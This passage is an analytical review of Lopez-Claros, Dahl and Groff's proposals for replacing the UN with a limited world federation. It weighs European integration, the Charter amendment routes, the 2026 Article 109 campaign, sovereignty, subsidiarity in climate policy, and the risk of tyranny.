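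In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Clark brought 48 people together in Dublin, New Hampshire. Some wanted a union of democracies only, but Clark persuaded the majority that any new order had to include the Soviet Union. Their Dublin Declaration called for replacing the UN with a world federal government. This government would have a weighted legislature, courts, arms inspectors and police, with powers limited to preventing war. Many Americans thought the declaration disloyal to the new UN, and it had little immediate effect. Yet 111 members of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a 1949 resolution to make world federation a goal of American foreign policy.

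Clark and Louis Sohn later turned these principles into a full revision of the Charter, *World Peace through World Law* (1958). The diplomat George Kennan thought the plan impractical when it appeared. By 1981 he found its logic more compelling, but he still thought it was too early to apply it worldwide and saw more hope in regional efforts.

### Europe as the working example

The authors' best regional case is the EU, the subject of their chapter *European Integration*. An earlier attempt at union failed in June 1940, when Winston Churchill offered to merge Britain and a nearly defeated France into one country with common citizenship. Most of the French cabinet opposed the offer, and Marshal Philippe Pétain dismissed it as "fusion with a corpse". The authors conclude that leaders cannot create a federation unless citizens see its benefits.

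Jean Monnet, who had helped to draft Churchill's offer, took a slower approach after the war. In 1951 six countries put their coal and steel industries under common institutions. A plan for a common army failed, so they turned to trade and founded the European Economic Community in 1957. In 1966 they accepted that any member could block a decision by claiming a vital interest, and progress slowed. The Single European Act of 1987 allowed weighted majority voting on about 300 measures to create a single market. The largest countries each had ten of the 76 votes, and Luxembourg had two. Over the next 18 months or so, ministers took 150 decisions, about as many as they had once taken in a decade.

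This is good evidence that governments will accept majority voting if it comes in stages and they can see what they gain. But the world lacks several of the conditions that helped in Europe. Every EU member must be a democracy, respect human rights and take part in the single market. The authors cite figures showing that nearly a third of the world's countries were authoritarian in 2018, including China and Russia. European countries are also close together and share much of their religious and cultural heritage. Businesses pushed for the single market because they feared falling behind the United States and Japan, and the world as a whole has no outside competitor to create similar pressure.

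The authors reject the claim that the world is too large and diverse to unite, arguing that transport and communications have brought people closer. They also cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found across 82 countries that most societies rank basic values in a similar order. Shared values may make cooperation easier, but people who hold them can still distrust a legislature in which foreigners greatly outnumber them.

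Europe is a weaker precedent for the authors' security proposals than for the rest of their plan. These proposals would also require the most of states. Each EU member can still block most decisions on foreign policy and defence, and France and the United Kingdom kept their nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom was also able to leave the EU in 2020, whereas the authors would enforce disarmament even on states outside the UN.

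### Two ways to amend the Charter

Chapter XVIII of the UN Charter contains two procedures for changing it. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it from meeting. But its proposals need the same ratifications as any other amendment, so a permanent member could take part in the negotiations and still block the result by refusing to ratify it.

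Article 109 of the Charter made it easier to call a review conference at the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955. As Ryan (2026) recounts in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, the Assembly decided that November to hold one "at an appropriate time". The Security Council concurred despite a Soviet vote against, but the conference has still not taken place.

Permanent members sometimes change their minds about Charter amendments. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by August 1965. Ryan thinks they gave way because decolonisation had brought in so many new members. The authors also take encouragement from this history, but giving up a veto is much harder than accepting a few more Council members, and Ryan points out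 that the enlargement left the veto untouched.

### Ways round the block

*Some Immediate Steps Forward* describes three possible futures. In the one called rational, leaders see the dangers coming, hold a review conference and adopt reforms like those in the book, and even the permanent members agree. In "business as usual", governments make small changes and drift towards disaster. In the third, a world war or runaway warming has already killed billions of people, and the survivors have to build global institutions with whatever they have left.

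The authors prefer the rational route, but their own history suggests that large reforms follow disasters. The League, the UN and the European Community all came after world wars. The authors reply that a collapsed society would find reform far harder, and they suggest that a series of smaller crises might bring it about step by step. Covid-19 was an early test of that idea. In 2025 governments adopted a World Health Organization agreement on pandemics, but it is another treaty that states can decline to join.

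If a permanent member blocked a new Charter, Lopez-Claros and colleagues would have a coalition of willing governments, mostly from middle-sized countries, go ahead without that member. As a last resort, the coalition could found a successor to the UN. The authors cite a declaration from the San Francisco conference that recognised a state's right to withdraw if an amendment won the necessary majority but was not ratified. The new organisation could take over the UN's agencies, much as the UN replaced the League, and reluctant states would join once they saw the benefits.

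However, the most powerful states of the time led the move from the League to the UN. A successor without the United States and China would lose more than a third of the income the authors plan for. If Russia stayed out too, about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads would belong to states outside it.

The authors cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the International Criminal Court as evidence that progress is possible without the great powers. In both cases, campaigners and like-minded governments wrote the rules first and hoped powerful states would follow. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. Five of Russia's neighbours have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

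Such coalitions work best where members can achieve something on their own. A country that destroys its own landmines makes its fields safer whatever other countries do. A ban on nuclear weapons achieves much less without the countries that have them, and none of those countries has joined the 2017 treaty, which the authors also list as a success.

The authors also suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a World Parliamentary Assembly that would only advise the General Assembly. Binding limits on greenhouse gases could then bring countries closer together, as sharing control of coal and steel did in Europe. The authors take the unanimous adoption of the Paris Agreement as a sign that climate change could unite governments. But voluntary targets made it easier for governments to agree in Paris, and binding limits would replace them.

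### The campaign in 2026

The authors thought a major world conference on global institutions might be realistic in 2025, the UN's 80th anniversary. No such conference took place, but a Charter review conference now has more open support than when they wrote. The Stimson Center (2026) traces the main group campaigning for one, the Article 109 Coalition, to a meeting of civil society organisations in Nairobi in 2024. Lopez-Claros's Global Governance Forum used to host the coalition's web page. The group adopted its present name in September 2025 at an event in New York, where the former Irish president Mary Robinson gave the main speech, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*.

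Some governments now support reviewing the Charter. Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a review conference in November 2024. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the use of Article 109 in 2025 and that Romania called for it in 2026. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. The Article 109 Coalition reported in *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) that the Club de Madrid, a group of former heads of state and government, had backed a conference in June. In October the Arab Parliament also supported the idea, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Dostor.

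This is still far short of the 129 votes the campaign needs in the Assembly. Haner counts 148 countries that called for UN reform in September 2025, but some of them may not want to reopen the Charter.

Ryan thinks a conference would be worthwhile even if the permanent members blocked every amendment, because it would put them under public pressure and give governments a chance to agree on how to apply the existing Charter. For example, Article 27(3) requires a state to abstain from some Security Council votes on disputes in which it is involved, but members rarely apply it. Negotiations on Security Council reform, the usual alternative, have continued since 2009 without an agreed package.

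Some governments fear that a conference would give others a chance to weaken commitments on human rights and gender equality. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, replies in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that attempts to do this in the General Assembly have failed to win two-thirds majorities. Ryan agrees that the high threshold would make a harmful amendment difficult, but says it would not by itself prevent a damaging declaration.

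A conference might also produce a Charter quite different from the one the authors propose. Aly sees the conference as a chance for the global majority, including the many countries still under colonial rule in 1945, to gain more power. The authors' voting formula would reduce the voting weight of most small states, and those states would have an equal vote at the conference on whether to adopt it.

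## What would happen to national sovereignty?

A government that accepted the Charter proposed by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would lose its right to refuse a law it disliked. They think it would lose less than it feared, because giving up absolute sovereignty would help it keep its national autonomy. Absolute sovereignty is the doctrine that a state is subject to no authority above it, at home or abroad. National autonomy is a state's practical ability to protect its people and run its own affairs.

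### The case against absolute sovereignty

Lopez-Claros and colleagues accept that absolute sovereignty may have suited an earlier scale of human organisation. They take their description of it from Cord Meyer, a wounded veteran who attended the San Francisco conference with the American delegation. Meyer wrote in 1945 that every nation claimed freedom from interference in its internal affairs and the freedom to decide as it wished in its external ones. Lopez-Claros and colleagues think both freedoms now do great harm.

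Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff argue that leaders use the rule against outside interference to hide abuse and corruption at home. Sovereignty also makes a government responsible only for its own citizens and lets it decide who they are. Refugees, stateless people and people whose births nobody registered may then have no government to speak for them.

States' freedom to go to war led to two world wars, and a state that fights with nuclear weapons could now destroy itself along with its enemy. The UN Charter already forbids most wars, so the objection in *Global Governance* is that states still judge their own cases and keep the weapons to act on their judgments.

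Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff are more cautious about former colonies. Sovereignty was a "rallying cry" during decolonisation, they write, when new states took charge of their territory and natural wealth, and they expect many countries to resist any challenge to it. This acknowledgement is fairly mild, given that former colonies had already lived under an authority above them and independence did not always end foreign interference. Belgium sent troops into the Congo less than two weeks after it became independent in 1960, and then backed the breakaway of Katanga, its richest mining province. People in former colonies will see even a carefully drafted list of grounds for outside intervention differently from people in the countries that ruled them.

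### Control that has already gone

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's main reply to defenders of sovereignty is that states have already lost much of the control they want to protect. A government may have the legal right to run its economy, but companies can move elsewhere if it taxes them properly. They describe a race to the bottom, in which countries cut taxes and loosen environmental rules to attract investment. Pollution and missiles cross borders regardless of the law, and legal equality did little to protect Grenada from the United States' invasion in 1983. They argue that shared law would give governments back some of this control.

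Corporate tax is a good example. The average rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to under 25 percent. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 percent for large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-based groups from the main rules. The United States, the strongest participant, got an exemption from a voluntary arrangement, much as Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would expect.

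Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff find the clearest statement of their case in a speech that William Fulbright, then a first-term congressman from Arkansas, gave in New York in September 1943, and they quote it at length. Fulbright called the fear of sacrificing sovereignty "a very red herring". He argued that sovereignty meant control over one's own affairs and belonged to the people, who had already delegated parts of it to city, county, state and federal governments. Twice in 25 years, Americans had ended up in wars they did not want, so he considered their control over their own future incomplete. If they could repair it by delegating a limited power to an agency that would prevent war, and took part in that agency fully and equally with others, he believed they would be giving up nothing.

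Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff point out that some countries' constitutions already accept limits on sovereignty. Italy's 1948 constitution accepts limits that are necessary for peace, provided other states accept them too, and Germany's has a similar clause.

### What the reply leaves out

Fulbright is right that delegating a power can leave people with more control overall. But unlike an agent, who normally follows the client's instructions, an assembly can overrule a member that has delegated power to it. Under the book's voting formula, China, India and the United States would together have about 28 percent of the votes, though they produce about half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The other members could set emission limits over the objections of all three.

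Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff suggest requiring a two-thirds majority of the 19 most populous nations for sensitive laws. This would protect large states, perhaps too much, because China and the United States would together hold about two-fifths of that group's votes and could block a law. That would bring back part of the veto.

People also accept defeat more easily in a community they feel they belong to. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes growing political opposition to the Paris Agreement and argues that the future of climate cooperation depends on national political battles. Opponents would find it easier to attack a target that foreigners had imposed than one their own government had chosen.

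Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's reply also applies to some states much more than others. The United States, with two oceans, a huge economy and a nuclear arsenal, is better able to protect itself than Tuvalu, which cannot hold back the sea. Pooling power offers the least to the most powerful states, and the UN Charter cannot be changed without their consent. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff cite the North Atlantic Treaty as proof that even the United States has accepted limits on its sovereignty. But the treaty lets each ally decide for itself what help it "deems necessary" after an attack, and leave with a year's notice.

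Leaving would be much harder under the book's plan. Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity* (2025), a study of how societies divide authority between levels, gives the example of the Ganda people in what is now Uganda. Before the fourteenth century, a clan head who was unhappy with the chief could withdraw from his authority, which gave the chief a reason to serve the clans' interests. EU members can also withdraw, but American states, which Fulbright used as an example of harmless delegation, cannot.

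Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff want disarmament enforced even on non-members because a state that could leave could also rearm. But a government that joined and later found the majority hostile would already have given up its weapons. Fulbright's argument works best for a limited power that people can take back, and the power to enforce disarmament would be very difficult to take back.

### Which powers should move up?

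Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff use the principle of subsidiarity to decide which of their powers states should hand over. Under this principle, the lowest level of government able to deal with a matter well should decide it.

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union contains the best-known legal version of subsidiarity. Outside areas where the EU has exclusive powers, it may act "only if and in so far as" its members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally. The EU must also be better able to achieve it "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". Article 5 also limits the EU to powers that its members have given it, so subsidiarity only governs how the EU uses those powers.

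The EU also has a procedure for applying subsidiarity. Under a protocol to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the European Commission must consult widely before it proposes a law. National parliaments then have eight weeks to object, and if enough of them do, the Commission must review its proposal. In 2012 it withdrew a proposal on the right to strike after such objections, but denied that it had breached the principle. The following year, parliaments objected to its plan for a European public prosecutor, but the Commission kept the plan.

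The book has little on subsidiarity. The index lists four pages, one in the discussion of population growth and three in the conclusion. *Values and Principles for an Enhanced International System* also mentions it once, in a list of good principles alongside efficiency and moderation. In their fullest statement of the principle, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff recommend "leaving the maximum responsibility as close to the level of implementation as possible" and moving up only what smaller units cannot handle. Global institutions would deal only with "inherently global" matters, such as peace and security, the global environment, basic human rights, parts of the world economy and the fair distribution of the world's resources.

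This creates a presumption in favour of local decisions, but it is hardly a usable test. A government that tortures its own citizens may harm nobody abroad, so human rights must be on the list for a moral reason rather than because of scale. The fair distribution of resources could cover almost any economic policy. Da Silva's *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers* (2023) argues more generally that subsidiarity as such is not a useful principle for dividing powers, because it gives no guidance on many questions that arise.

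### Greenhouse gases as an example

The principle is most helpful when one country's actions clearly affect all the others. Climate Change Cooperation's *The Themis Mechanism* (2026) explains that a country responsible for 1 percent of global emissions, such as the United Kingdom, gets only about 1 percent of the climate benefit from its own cuts. No country can keep global emissions at a safe level alone, so a global limit easily meets both conditions in the EU's version.

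The authors do not work through the details, but their principles suggest a division of this kind:

| Level | Decisions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Total emissions, each state's share, methods of measurement, penalties | Emissions anywhere warm the whole planet |
| National | Carbon taxes or regulation, energy sources, help for workers who lose their jobs | Countries have different resources and industries |
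| Local | Bus routes, building permits, sites for wind farms | Residents know the area and live with the results |

The global decisions would still be very hard to make. Düvel and García-Portela (2026) start from a carbon budget, the maximum amount of carbon dioxide humanity can still emit while limiting warming. Subsidiarity suggests that a global body should divide this budget, but not how. For example, the Assembly would have to decide whether emissions from a Chinese factory that makes phones for Europeans count against China's share or Europe's.

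Suppose the Assembly had power over emissions, which the draft Charter does not yet give it, and banned new coal power stations. India objects that it can stay within its emissions limit by capturing the carbon, so its choice of fuel is a national matter. India has a good case if the ban is meant to limit total emissions, but the Assembly has a better one if the ban is meant to stop countries from building plants that will run for 40 years. The principle of subsidiarity does not determine which purpose should count.

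Under the book's scheme, the dispute would go to the International Court of Justice, and India would normally have to obey the ban while it waited for a ruling. A small number of judges would then decide a large political question about energy for more than 1.4 billion people.

### Protecting states or protecting people

Andreas Follesdal, a political philosopher at the University of Oslo, explains why people can accept subsidiarity and still disagree about what it requires. In Follesdal's account, the principle puts the burden of argument on those who want to centralise a power, but what counts as a good enough argument depends on what the principle is meant to protect.

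Follesdal calls some versions of subsidiarity "immunity-protecting" because they mainly shield local units from outside interference. The Iroquois council, for instance, could deal with war and treaties but could not interfere in a member nation's internal affairs. In "person-promoting" versions, what matters is how an arrangement affects individuals. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that responsibility for people in need fell first to the family, then to the community, and finally to the ruler, who had to hold back at first but keep granaries as a last resort.

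These versions would lead to very different climate laws. An immunity-protecting version might let the Assembly limit each country's emissions but leave everything else to national governments. A stricter version might require each state's consent even for the limit. Follesdal's earlier paper, *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law*, reports that some scholars have used subsidiarity to defend state consent and weak sanctions, the two features of international law that Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff most want to change. A person-promoting version could require rich countries to pay for clean power in poor ones. It could also let the Assembly act against a government that met its limit by cutting off electricity to an unpopular minority.

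Follesdal finds the person-promoting versions easier to justify, but notes that they give weaker support for keeping power local. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff want some of both. They suggest a Declaration of National Rights and Responsibilities, which courts would uphold, to protect states from global overreach. But they would also define extreme conditions that justify interference, such as a failed government, severe abuse of power or uncontrolled corruption.

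Follesdal concludes that subsidiarity helps only once people have agreed on their ultimate objectives. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff propose that the reformed General Assembly compile the system's core values as one of its first tasks and make them legally binding. The Assembly would therefore help define the objectives that courts later used to judge its own powers.

### Could a world authority become a tyranny?

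The best-known warning against world government comes from Immanuel Kant, whom Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff usually treat as an ally. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, in which one power had absorbed all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

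Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff propose a much more limited government than a universal monarchy. But Kant's warning about such a monarchy still matters for any authority with most of the world's organised force, because its victims would have nowhere to flee and no outside power to help them.

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff acknowledge the common worry that a world government would be more remote than a national one, "with no way to go back if it gets out of hand". They admit that no existing system could serve as a perfect model. Their main safeguard is to limit the Assembly to the powers listed in the Charter. A Bill of Rights would protect individuals, independent courts would hear complaints, and a council, rather than a president, would hold executive power. An advisory Chamber of Civil Society would monitor the institutions. The Assembly's powers would be reviewed every five years, and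 the whole Charter every ten.

These protections are sensible, and several federal countries have kept similar ones for generations, but limited powers can grow. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A world court could apply the same reasoning to emissions from cars, cattle and cement.

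The grounds for intervention are also broad. In 2024 Transparency International scored more than two-thirds of countries below 50 out of 100 on its corruption index, so the scope for intervention would depend heavily on how "uncontrolled" was defined.

The system would also include authoritarian governments. In one-party states, the ruling party would in practice pick the Assembly's first representatives, who would help write the laws and core values that are supposed to protect people from abuse.

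### Many centres instead of one

Other scholars doubt that the world needs a single centre. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, describe international organisations, networks of governments and private authorities working alongside one another, sometimes cooperating and sometimes in conflict. Lopez-Claros and colleagues see this lack of order as part of the problem, and complain that environmental policy relies on ad hoc cooperation, voluntary compliance and "large doses of hope".

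Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, was more hopeful about overlapping authorities. In studies of American cities, Ostrom and colleagues found that large central police departments were no better than smaller ones at services such as patrols, though larger units suited specialised work such as crime laboratories. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should not wait for a global solution. Many emission cuts bring local benefits such as cleaner air, and places can try different methods and learn from one another.

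Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's best answer is that local efforts leave gaps. Ostrom accepted that some places would free-ride on others' emissions cuts and that polluting industries might move, and she still wanted a global treaty as one part of the response. Local efforts can also do little about nuclear disarmament, because cities have no weapons to give up and a state that disarms alone may feel less safe.

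The economist Dani Rodrik challenges the book's claim that governments have lost control of their economies. In *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), he argued that countries cannot fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would keep integration and democracy by moving more political power to the global level. Rodrik thinks the world is too diverse for that and would limit integration instead, so that countries can protect their own social standards. In his view, governments gave up some economic control by opening their markets and can take it back without a world legislature.

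In *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (2020), Rodrik argues that most bad economic policies mainly hurt the country that adopts them, and that the remedy is usually better domestic government. He makes exceptions for policies that enrich one country by harming others and for truly global problems such as climate change. His view would remove much of economic policy from Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff's list of global matters, but it would leave climate change, one of their strongest cases.
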